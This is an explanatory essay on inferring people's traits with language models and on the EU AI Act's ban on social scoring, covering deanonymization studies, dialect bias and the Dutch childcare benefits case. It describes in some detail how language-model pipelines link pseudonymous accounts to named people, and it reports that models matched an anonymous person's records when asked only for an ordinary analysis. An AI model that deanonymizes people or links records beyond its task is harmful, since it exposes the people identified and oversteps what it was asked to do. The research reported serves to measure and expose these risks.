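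Gambling companies hold data that they could use to protect vulnerable customers or to exploit them. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes models that predict how much customers will bet, win and lose, and others that identify problem gamblers. A company could use a list of likely problem gamblers to offer them deposit limits or to send them a bonus on payday. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans some exploitation of vulnerabilities, but not detecting them.

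Even well-meant monitoring is hard for outsiders to assess. Bloom and colleagues note that technology companies increasingly scan for suicide-related text, sometimes through partnerships with schools, and that outside researchers have not been able to review these proprietary systems.

Exploitation also requires less accuracy than medicine does. GPT-4.1 mini flagged about 40 of the 555 interviewees as depressed, and about 23 of them were. A clinic that relied on it would have missed 58 patients with depression. Someone selling a worthless cure would have a list on which 57% of the people had depression, compared with 15% of the whole group, and would lose nothing because of the patients the model missed. A charity advertising its helpline could use the same list, because showing the number to someone who didn't need it would cost almost nothing.

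## Inference from behaviour, and linking a profile to a named person

People also leave records that contain none of their own writing, such as their purchases, the videos they watch and the advertisements websites show them. A language model can infer traits from these records if someone first turns them into words.

A program describes each item in a line or two, for instance "advertisement for a river cruise, retired couple on deck". The language model reads a batch of descriptions and notes what they suggest about the person. It then combines its notes, which may cover months or years, into one profile.

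Most items reveal very little on their own, so the inference depends largely on combining them. Suppose 20% of a site's users are over 65, and the cruise advertisement appears twice as often in their feeds as in other people's. Seeing it raises the odds that a user is over 65 from 1:4 to 2:4, or from 20% to 33%. Three unrelated hints of the same strength would raise the odds to 8:4, or 67%. A language model forms an overall judgement instead of doing this calculation, and it may count one hint several times, since advertisements for cruises and hearing aids may both appear because the site has predicted that the user is old.

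### Advertisements

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested the method on advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers answered questions about themselves and installed a browser plug-in that recorded the advertisements, of which 435,314 remained after filtering. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, wrote notes on each session, and then guessed six of each person's traits from all its notes on that person.

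The table gives the share of correct guesses. One baseline guesses at random in proportion to national figures. The other always picks the largest group among the volunteers, though a stranger would not know in advance which group that is.

| Trait | Possible answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Random draw from national figures | Always the volunteers' largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 75% | 50% | 64% |
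| Age | 7 | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Education | 3 | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Employment | 3 | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Party | 5 | 40% | 20% | 37% |
| Income | 12 | 9% | 8% | 16% |

The model was most clearly successful at guessing age. Its guesses were off by less than one age bracket on average, and most brackets spanned ten years. On party, it was only three points better than answering "Labor" every time, though it did much better than the random draw. The volunteers were also politically unusual, with only 28 supporting the Liberal–National Coalition, one of the country's two main political blocs, so the test shows little about whether the model can tell left-wing people from right-wing people. The model did no better than chance at naming the exact income bracket, although its wrong answers tended to be closer to the truth than random ones.

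When the model saw a single sitting, its accuracy on age was 20%, half of what it was with the longer record. Shuffling the order of each person's sittings lowered accuracy on age slightly, to 38%, and did not change accuracy on party. The model was therefore mostly combining hints from separate sittings rather than following changes in someone's life.

Six people also guessed the traits behind 100 sittings. They averaged 74% on gender, about the same as the best newer models, and 22% on age, where the models scored 29% to 36%. The comparison is loose because the people saw the images while the models read descriptions. Gemini was far faster, processing 100 sittings in a little over two minutes for 18 cents, while a person took about two hours.

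The advertisements people see reveal their traits because the platform has already done some profiling. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by political beliefs, health causes, religious practices or sexual orientation. Its delivery system still favours people who are likely to respond, which tends to sort users by age, sex and income. Anyone who can see a user's feed, such as the maker of a browser extension, can therefore recover part of the platform's profile of that user. Even people who stop posting can't easily avoid advertisements.

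Search histories reveal more about some traits than ChatGPT conversations do. Zaman and Garimella also collected Google and YouTube records from 212 of their Indian participants and had the same open-weight model read them. YouTube searches were best for religion, with a weighted F1 of 0.83, and Google searches were best for income, at 0.62. ChatGPT conversations were best for age, education and the person's vote in the 2024 election, though the score for the vote was only 0.52. Lists of watched videos did worst on five of the six traits, probably because people watch many videos they never searched for. Scores for gender were high, at 0.86 to 0.90, but 82% of the group were men, so always answering "male" would have scored about 0.74. The researchers had also recorded each person's caste but refused to test whether a model could infer it, because they feared legitimising caste profiling.

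### A bank's customers

Anyone profiling millions of people has to consider the cost. In *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) describe a system that a major Japanese bank runs on tens of millions of customers. They estimate that having a language model read every customer's transactions would cost $10,000 to $100,000, and that the bank would have to pay again each time it updated the profiles.

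Their system uses a language model to analyse types of payment instead of individual customers. It groups transactions into patterns by the other party's name and the direction of the money. About 50,000 patterns cover roughly 95% of the bank's transactions. For each pattern, the model first works out what the other party does, searching the web if necessary. It then describes the kinds of people who make or receive such payments and estimates how common each kind is among them. The system applies these descriptions to every customer with a matching payment. This costs about a 300th as much as reading each customer's history, and the system only has to call the model again when a new pattern appears.

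One pattern in the paper involves payments between customers and a company that provides cleaning, babysitting and care for the elderly. The model's leading description of customers who pay the company is a busy parent in a two-income household, with an estimated probability of 0.45, while its leading description of customers the company pays is a member of staff, at 0.50. If the 0.45 estimate is right, the busy parent description is wrong for more than half of the customers who pay. A man who hires a cleaner for his mother would also be described as a busy parent, although other payments may correct this.

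The bank uses the results for marketing. Staff used to read individual transactions and write short descriptions by hand, which limited them to a few selected audiences. They can now search a database for customers by written description or by about 149 tags, such as one for people planning their retirement assets and inheritance. The system also covers life events that staff had not tried to infer, such as a recent payment to a wedding venue or a maternity clinic. Whether the law would treat such a database as social scoring depends largely on how the bank treats the people in it.

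Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 Americans who had shared their Amazon purchases and answered a survey. They did not test whether the tags are true of the bank's customers. Across ten traits the average AUC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The method was fairly good at detecting a pregnancy (0.78) or a new child (0.74), but no better than chance at detecting a lost job or a divorce. A model that read each person's full purchase history also averaged 0.61, so the shortcut lost little accuracy, though neither average was far above chance.

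The Amazon test is a poor substitute for a test at the bank. Product names are more specific than company names, and the bank's version infers different things, chiefly occupation and family role. The researchers also didn't compare their system with a simpler classifier, or check whether a description with an estimate of 0.45 fits 45% of the people who get it. They calculate that over 99.9% of customers have at least one payment that the system can describe, but they treat a customer's payments as unrelated. A customer who mainly pays small businesses whose names the system can't resolve may have none.

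They left sexual orientation out of the system on ethical grounds. They argue that responsibility for discrimination lies with the policy for choosing whom to target, not with the database.

### From a profile to a name

The bank knows its customers' names, whereas the author of a pseudonymous account has some protection as long as nobody can connect the profile to a person. But a detailed enough profile fits only one person. Suppose someone's posts reveal four unrelated traits, each shared by one person in 50. Only one person in 6.25 million (50 × 50 × 50 × 50) has all four. In a country of 60 million, about ten people would fit, and a fifth such trait would usually leave only the writer. Real traits often occur together, so each one narrows the group more slowly than this, but a rare job or hobby can be shared by far fewer than one person in 50.

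For a long time, the hard part of linking a profile to a named person was finding the one person who fits it. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared films, scores and dates, so it needed data already organised in columns. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the method and language models on pools of 1,000 Netflix users, using slightly altered ratings as the clue. With eight ratings per person, the older method found the right user 98% of the time and GPT-5 99%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79%, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%, so not every language model beats the older method on data that suits it.

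Language models make more of a difference with free text, which the older method can't read at all.

### Extraction, search and verification

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to find the pseudonymous accounts of people whose names they knew. They started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then mixed these accounts with about 89,000 others.

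In the extraction step, a language model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what it reveals about the writer. The search step converts the summaries into embeddings and picks the 100 accounts whose summaries are most similar to the LinkedIn profile. In the verification step, one model picks the most likely of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the match and gives a confidence score. The system makes a guess only if the score is high enough.

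Raising the required confidence makes the guesses more reliable but leaves more people unidentified. The researchers therefore fixed the precision, meaning the share of guesses that are right, and reported recall, the share of the 987 people whom the system correctly matched:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
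| Extraction, search and verification | 54.2% | 45.1% |

To adapt the Netflix method, the researchers represented each person as a checklist of 332 items, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave rarer items more weight. The adapted method failed almost completely, which shows that it works poorly on free text but doesn't show that it was weak for film ratings.

The 45.1% recall figure is uncertain. At 99% precision, the system can make only four or five mistakes in about 450 guesses, so a few more or fewer errors would change the result a lot. In the paper's separate analysis of pool size, recall was 33.0% at the same precision and with the same 89,000 candidates.

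The task gets only moderately harder as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers project about 45% for a million candidates, assuming the same trend continues.

The amount of relevant information matters more. In a second test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a large film forum with the same people's comments in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. Recall was 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it ranged from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test, they split Reddit accounts into earlier and later halves, a year apart, and let the system use everything in the comments. It rejoined about a third of the accounts at 99% precision from a pool of 10,000.

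### How far the results apply to real accounts

The people in the first test had linked their forum account to their real name, so they had little reason to hide. Someone who wants to stay anonymous will probably reveal less, and Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may be too high for such people. They expect their rate of wrong guesses to apply better to them.

That depends on how many of the accounts have a match to find. In the main tests, every person did. In real use, many of the people behind a forum's accounts will not be in the attacker's list at all, and any guess about them is wrong. If π is the share of people with a match, the paper gives precision as

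πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

where R is recall, W is the share of people with a match whom the system links to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match whom it links to anyone. Suppose R is 50% and both error rates are 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is 98%. If one person in ten does, it falls to 83%, and if one in 100 does, to 33%.

An attacker can compensate by guessing only when the system is very confident. For the split Reddit accounts, the researchers estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system would still find 9% of those people at 90% precision. By the formula, that would require no more than about one false link per million people without a match. They tested 5,000 such people, too few to establish an error rate that low.

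The researchers also gave an agent with web search the summaries of 338 Hacker News users, without a list of candidates. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. They then tried the agent on real interviews in which 33 scientists had discussed their work anonymously. It gave names for 11 of the scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though nobody has confirmed them.

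### Tests on interviews, searches and chatbot prompts

A later test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), uses interviews whose subjects the researchers know. A language model wrote 822 invented interviews containing true facts about real people, all of whom had answered questions from the public on Reddit under their own identity. Other models then tried to name the subjects. The five best setups could suggest several names for each interview, and they included the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Two of the five used open-weight models. Three open-weight models could also each name between 15% and 28% of the subjects without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

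Models' confidence was a poor guide to their personality estimates, but it is a good guide to whether they have named the right person. For the six strongest setups with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the model marked as highly confident. The subjects all have a public presence online, so the results don't show how easily a model could name an ordinary person.

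Removing names gives little protection. Wen and Li took 143 interviews whose subjects at least one setup had identified, and used software to mask names, places and organisations. At least one setup could still identify 85% of the subjects, because a job, a project and a period of years may together be enough to identify someone.

How much someone can hide also depends on the kind of text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studied services that pass users' messages to a chatbot company without revealing who sent them. By comparing these messages with users' earlier conversations, the researchers could link at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of coding assistant users, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. Their matching threshold was loose, and also wrongly matched one in ten people who were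 not in the records.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) compared researchers with language models at identifying who wrote anonymised scientific papers. The researchers succeeded 11% of the time and the models 42%. Scientific papers are an unusually easy target because the people who write them have usually published on the same subject before.

Models can also link records without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymous and one not, that had one person in common, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still matched that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%.

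The same researchers returned to the search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent with web access found ten people whose identities they could corroborate. Because they picked promising cases, this result doesn't show how often the method would work on search histories in general. For those ten people, any searches about illness, debt or a family crisis would now be linked to their names.

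A wrong match attributes everything the interviewee revealed to someone else. In Wen and Li's test, the correct person sometimes appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer. In 82% of those cases, it named another specific person.

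## What goes wrong when trait estimates become scores

Anyone who acts on trait estimates has to turn them into something usable, such as a rank, a flag or a mark out of ten, and this step usually drops the uncertainty. An applicant who scores 4 out of 10 for conscientiousness looks the same to a recruiter whether the model read fifty of their emails or one. The scores can still be useful to the recruiter, whose good and bad guesses balance out over hundreds of applicants, but that doesn't help an applicant who was misjudged.

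### Rare traits and false alarms

Suppose a test is right 85% of the time, both for people who have a trait and for people who don't. Among a million people, 1% of whom have the trait, it correctly flags 8,500 of the 10,000 who have it. It also flags 15% of the other 990,000, or 148,500 people. Only about 5% of the 157,000 people it flags have the trait.

The seller can truthfully call this test 85% accurate, and a buyer could easily take that to mean that 85% of the flagged people have the trait. That would be true only if half the population had it. The table gives the share of flagged people who really have the trait:

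| Test is right for | Trait held by 1% | Trait held by 10% | Trait held by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of people | 5% | 39% | 85% |
| 95% of people | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 99% of people | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% of people | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A flag that is right 5% of the time would still be useful to an advertiser, because flagged people are about five times as likely as average to have the trait. But if people lose a tenancy because they were flagged, about 19 in 20 of them never had the trait.

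Suppose the flagged people were given a second test of the same quality, whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Among those flagged again, the share who have the trait would rise to about 24%. Running the same model again helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes, as GPT-4.1 mini did when it rated interviewees' conscientiousness.

### Ranking two people

Many scores exist to put people in order. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, showed how to convert a correlation into a probability that is easier to interpret. If estimates and true traits both follow bell curves, the chance of ranking two randomly chosen people correctly is

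1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Models' estimates of personality from ordinary posts have a correlation of about 0.3 with the trait. At that level, the person with the higher estimate in a pair has more of the trait about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Ranking three pairs in four correctly takes a correlation of 0.71. Ranking nine in ten correctly takes 0.95, which is higher than the correlation between scores on most personality questionnaires when the same people take them twice.

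An employer may still gain from such a weak score, for example by shortlisting the 100 of 1,000 applicants who score highest on conscientiousness. If the scores correlate with the actual trait at r = 0.3, the shortlisted group is on average about half a standard deviation more conscientious than the whole pool. But the list includes only about 22 of the 100 most conscientious applicants, and the other 78 lose their chance to less conscientious people.

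### Whose scores are wrong

Mistakes tend to fall on people who don't fit the pattern a model has learned for their group. Women who ask about Linux are an example, because the model that Zaman and Garimella tested treated such questions as a sign that the user was a man.

Overall accuracy can hide a much higher error rate in one group. Suppose the test's false alarm rate is 30% instead of 15% for a group of 100,000 among the million people above. It would wrongly flag 29,700 of them instead of 14,850, but its accuracy over the whole million would fall only from 85% to 83.5%.

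Researchers have studied this problem most closely for dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners describe speakers they hear in recordings of different dialects. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the writers, without telling the models anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with significantly less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they also chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

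Larger models were no less prejudiced against the dialect. Training on human feedback, which steers a model towards answers people prefer, made models describe African Americans more favourably when a prompt named their race, but left the prejudice against the dialect in place. A developer who tests for racism only by asking a model about racial groups would therefore probably miss this prejudice.

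Newer models have the same problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested how ten models from several parts of the world judged people as neighbours, roommates or tenants. Nine judged speakers of African American English more negatively as neighbours, and all ten did so as roommates. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that GPT-5 Mini linked writing in dialect with being uneducated as strongly as the scale allowed, and that this affected its decisions about people. Naming the dialect outright made the bias worse, unlike naming race in the American study. This fits the paper's remark that safety work has focused on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect.

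*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more bias when they compare two tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect, than when they rate each tweet separately. A letting agent asks for the same kind of comparison when they paste in two applications and ask which person would make the better tenant.

One likely cause is that models are trained on little text in these dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because the filters that clean the data remove a disproportionate amount of it. The programs that score a model's answers during training also tend to give lower scores to answers written in the dialect. People who write in a second language, or in other ways that are rare in the training text, may face similar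 errors, though these studies did not test this.

Careful prompting reduces bias in some models. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), giving Claude Haiku a role to play cut the gap between its bias scores for the two dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 on a ten-point scale. The same technique failed with Llama 3.2, and asking that model to reason step by step made its bias worse. A user who copies a prompt that worked on one model could therefore make another more biased.

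Dialect can improve one estimate and worsen another. The invented writer's phrase "wash the close" gave a model good evidence that they live in Glasgow, but none about whether they pay their rent on time.

### When a score helps to make itself true

A score can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. If a lender's model rates a borrower as risky, the lender may charge 30% interest instead of 10%. On a one-year loan of €5,000, the borrower owes €6,500 instead of €5,500, and some borrowers who could have repaid the smaller sum will default. Their defaults will seem to confirm the model's predictions. Similarly, an applicant rejected by several letting agencies may have to move from one short let to another, and the next agency's model may treat the frequent moves as a sign of unreliability.

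Decisions based on scores also limit what an organisation can learn about its mistakes. A recruiter finds out when a highly rated applicant does badly in the job, but never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

Inspections can distort the evidence in another way. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 benefit claims, and 5% of the claims in each contain a mistake. An office that distrusts district A checks 2,000 claims there and 500 in district B, and finds 100 mistakes in A and 25 in B. A model that treats unchecked claims as correct will estimate that mistakes are four times as common in A, and an office that follows the model will send even more inspectors there. Checking a random sample of claims in each district would show that the rates are about equal.

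### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model on childcare benefits for more than six years and wrongly accused many parents of fraud. The model was a self-learning algorithm, not a language model, and it weighed dozens of indicators, according to the Dutch data protection authority's fine decision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

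The Dutch state refunds part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, describes a model that gave each new application or change a risk score from 0 to 1 every month from April 2013 to November 2019. The average score was 0.05. Staff checked the highest-scoring cases by hand, as many as they had time for, without knowing the scores or the reasons for them.

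The indicators included income, number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. Another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The ministry explained that staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, and that a fraud affair involving Bulgarians was in the news when they built the model. Even if the pattern was real, the model treated a careful Swedish parent as a greater risk because of other people's mistakes.

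A high score led to delays, and new applicants could wait a month or several months for their money. The ministry says that people already receiving benefits kept their payments and waited only for any increase they had requested, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that the authority suspended the benefits of parents the model selected.

The worst harm came from how the authority treated families afterwards. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature or a late contribution was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefits a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials could label parents as fraudsters however small the mistake. Those who owed more than €3,000 were also automatically labelled as having acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments. Families lost their homes,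 and some parents divorced. The authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming benefits. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. A more accurate model might not have helped much, because it would still have picked out parents who had forgotten a signature, and the rules would still have ruined them. The score determined which families faced those rules first. Among the thousand highest scores, the ministry found a disproportionate number of people with family incomes under €20,000, without a partner or without Dutch nationality. It attributed part of this to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias.

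The case is a less clear example of feedback. The authority retrained the model partly on cases the model had selected, which risks the kind of distortion described above, but it also used randomly selected cases. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the nationality indicator lost influence over the years as the training data included more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The authority removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018.

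The data protection authority judged the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this, for storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and for using nationality in searches for organised fraud. It also found that the risk model counted as profiling under the GDPR.

Estimates put the number of victims in the tens of thousands, but the count is uncertain. In June 2026, Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* reported a newspaper investigation's finding that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The repair is unfinished. The compensation budget is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of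 parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), asked the government about a court ruling, published in November 2026, that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

### Random checks instead of profiles

In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination called for the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who helped lead the work, says in the University of Amsterdam interview *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that nobody has convincingly shown that profiling works, and that random checks are at least as effective.

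The claim about random checks can't hold everywhere. In the example of the million people, checking flagged people finds the trait five times as often as checking people at random, and any model with real predictive power will do better than random checks. But the advantage may be small for something as hard to predict as fraud. Random checks also spread the burden evenly and let an agency measure how common mistakes are.

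Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that better data can't fix risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It objects that risk scores depend on how closely people resemble past offenders, not on anything they have done. Developers also can't observe a person's risk of committing a crime, so they train their systems on substitutes such as re-arrest, which depends partly on whom the police choose to stop. Human officials judge by resemblance too, but a prejudiced official affects fewer people than a model that scores every applicant in the country.

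### When the score is right

Better accuracy would reduce the number of people who suffer for traits they don't have, but it would expose more of those who do have them. With the 85% test, a flagged person could plausibly deny having the trait, because 95% of flagged people don't have it. If the test were right for 99.9% of people, 91% of those flagged would have it, and a denial would be much less believable. A model's mistakes give some protection to someone hiding their sexual orientation from a hostile family, but not much, because relatives may believe a wrong flag as readily as a right one. Everyone wrongly flagged also comes under the same suspicion.

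The main danger depends on the trait and on who uses the score. Most personality estimates are so weak that the main danger is a wrong score. Home town, age and sex are easier to infer from a long posting history, and for these traits exposure is the greater danger, especially if someone can link the account to a name.

An accurate estimate often benefits a person when the trait is relevant to the decision. Borrowers who repay their loans benefit when a lender's model predicts that they will. But people rarely expect a landlord to infer their politics from a comment about cars. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, notes that scoring people on data from an unrelated part of their lives usually goes against their reasonable expectations.

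Requiring scores to be accurate would help an applicant whom a model wrongly rates as careless, but not a woman whose employer correctly infers her pregnancy from her shopping before she has told anyone.

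## What the bans on social scoring forbid

The European Union's ban on social scoring, in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, depends on where information about a person came from and how somebody treats the person because of it. It contains no test of accuracy, so an employer who correctly infers a pregnancy from shopping records could break the ban, while a lender with an inaccurate credit model might not.

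The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later came the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), with about twenty examples of scoring that does or does not break it. The Guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The ban applies if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
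2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

### An AI system that rates people

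The ban applies to providers, who sell or launch a system, and to deployers, who use it, whether they are companies or public bodies. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only public authorities and those acting for them. The final text dropped that limit, which matters for trait inference because a letting agency can use a chatbot to infer people's traits as easily as a ministry can.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers only AI systems, so a clerk who ranks tenants by hand from their Facebook pages does not break it, even if the ranking is as unfair as a model's. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional activity, such as asking a chatbot about a first date, and military, defence and national security uses.

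The European Commission counts numbers, rankings and labels as scores. It reads "classification" broadly enough to include sorting people by age, sex or height without judging them. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include ethnicity, health, income and the type of car someone drives.

The Commission also distinguishes between known, inferred and predicted characteristics. Known characteristics are mostly verifiable facts that somebody gives the system. Inferred ones are derived from other information, usually by an AI system, and predicted ones are estimated from patterns with less than 100% accuracy. A chatbot's guess that a stranger is conscientious, left-wing or in debt is both inferred and predicted. A company therefore couldn't defend its score by arguing that the person never stated the trait or that the guess was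 wrong.

The Commission applies the phrase "over a certain period of time" to the data a system uses. The article's wording seems to apply it to the evaluation instead, as if a system had to keep rating people month after month, like the Dutch childcare benefits model. In the Commission's example, an asylum authority watches refugee camps with cameras and motion sensors and assesses which migrants might abscond. The condition is met if the footage spans a period of time.

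On that reading, a single request to a chatbot covers a long enough period if the pasted comments go back several years, but one cover letter probably does not. The Commission does not say how long the period must be. It wants authorities to consider all the circumstances so that nobody can get around the ban, for instance by cutting a long record into short pieces.

### A score that leads to worse treatment

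The treatment must result from the score, but the score need not be its only cause. If an official combines an AI system's rating with their own assessment, the ban can still apply, provided the rating played a "sufficiently important role". The European Commission does not define that phrase. A manager cannot avoid the ban by signing off every rejection without looking at the applicant, but might avoid it by showing that the score was only a minor factor.

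The organisation that treats people worse need not be the one that produced the score, as when an authority buys ratings from a credit agency. According to the Commission, nobody has to have been treated worse yet, as long as the system is intended to lead to such treatment or is capable of it. That test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can produce a score for almost anything.

Unfavourable treatment doesn't have to cause measurable harm. Singling people out for extra fraud inspections counts, even if the inspectors find nothing and nobody loses money. Rewarding some people can also count because it leaves others worse off, for example when an authority uses scores to decide who gets priority for housing. The people affected don't have to belong to a group that discrimination law protects.

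### Unrelated contexts

In most of the Commission's examples, data from one part of life affect decisions in another. In one example, a tax authority chooses which returns to inspect using income and assets, which are relevant, but also taxpayers' social habits and internet connections, which are not. In a second example, a labour agency considers unemployed people's marital status, chronic illnesses or addictions when deciding whether to support them. This resembles a Polish system for profiling the unemployed, which the authorities abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

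It is hard to decide what counts as unrelated. The European Commission looks for an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose, but organisations use machine learning to find connections that nobody had noticed. If a life insurer's model showed that people who spend more in off-licences die younger, the insurer could argue that the correlation makes the spending relevant.

The Commission's examples suggest, however, that a correlation alone is not enough to justify using data. The Commission treats an insurer's use of spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums as unacceptable scoring. It also considers the nationality of a claimant's spouse irrelevant to benefit fraud, although Dutch officials had believed they saw a pattern of that kind among applicants without Dutch nationality. If so, an organisation would need another reason to use the data, ideally a law that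 lists the data it may use. A court could still be more lenient with insurers, whose business consists of finding such correlations.

### Unjustified or disproportionate treatment

Scoring can be banned even when it uses data from a related context, if the consequences are too severe. One of the Commission's examples is a municipality that rates residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. Scores fall for reasons such as returning library books late, putting rubbish out on the wrong day or not volunteering enough. In another example, an agency takes children from their families because of a score that reflects missed doctors' appointments or traffic fines.

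Another example closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits case. A tax authority profiles claimants by income, dual nationality and social behaviour, then stops their payments and demands the money back. The Commission considers this both an unrelated use of data and disproportionate treatment. Under the AI Act, the Dutch authority might therefore have broken the ban even if its model had been accurate.

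This part of the ban is easier to apply to behaviour than to traits. An official can weigh a late library book against the loss of a benefit, but it is hard to say how grave introversion is. An applicant rejected because a model rated them as neurotic would probably have a stronger argument that the treatment was unjustified, or that the posts behind the rating had nothing to do with the job.

The invented letting agency, which had a chatbot read applicants' public posts and rejected everyone who scored below 5 out of 10, would probably break the ban. Small changes in what it does could alter the answer:

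| What the agency does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Rates applicants on years of public posts and rejects those with low scores | Banned, because the posts have no apparent connection with renting |
| Rates them on their record of paying rent | Outside the ban, if rejection is a proportionate response |
| Rates them on a single application letter | Probably outside, because the data don't span a period of time |
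| Rates them on their posts, but an employee makes every decision | Banned if the rating played an important enough role |
| Reads their posts without using AI | Outside |

### Scoring that remains legal

The Commission stresses that it does not want to stop lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. Its examples of permitted scoring are often close to its examples of banned scoring:

| Area | Social scoring | Outside the ban |
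|---|---|---|
| Credit | A credit agency judges an application for a housing loan on unrelated personal characteristics | A lender scores customers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances |
| Insurance | A life insurer sets premiums using spending data from a bank | A car insurer charges more because a tracking device shows that the driver speeds |
| Fraud | A welfare agency uses claimants' behaviour on social platforms or performance at work | A company uses customers' transactions and past history |
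| Refugee camps | An authority rates who might abscond, using cameras and sensors (banned if the other conditions are met) | An authority uses behaviour in the camp to decide on resettlement or employment |

The permitted practices must, above all, use relevant data and treat people proportionately. The driver's premium, for instance, may rise only in proportion to the risk. Laws for particular industries help define which data are relevant. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 2026, forbids lenders to use information from social networks when assessing borrowers. A bank that asked a chatbot to judge loan applicants by their posts would break that rule, and would find it much harder to argue that its scoring was lawful evaluation.

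The ban allows online platforms to profile users for safety reasons, and online shops to offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. Star ratings that passengers give to drivers are not social scoring unless somebody combines them with other information and has an AI system analyse the result. Police may use data from several parts of people's lives if the data are relevant to a criminal investigation and the treatment is proportionate. The ban normally doesn't cover scores for companies, but it may cover a score that combines ratings of all a company's employees and directly affects them.

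The EU ban does not cover targeted advertising as long as it relies on relevant data, complies with other EU law and does not lead to disproportionate treatment, such as exploitative price differences. An EU bank that used a database of customer tags like the Japanese bank's only for marketing would probably fall outside the ban. Using the tags to refuse customers a service could be social scoring.

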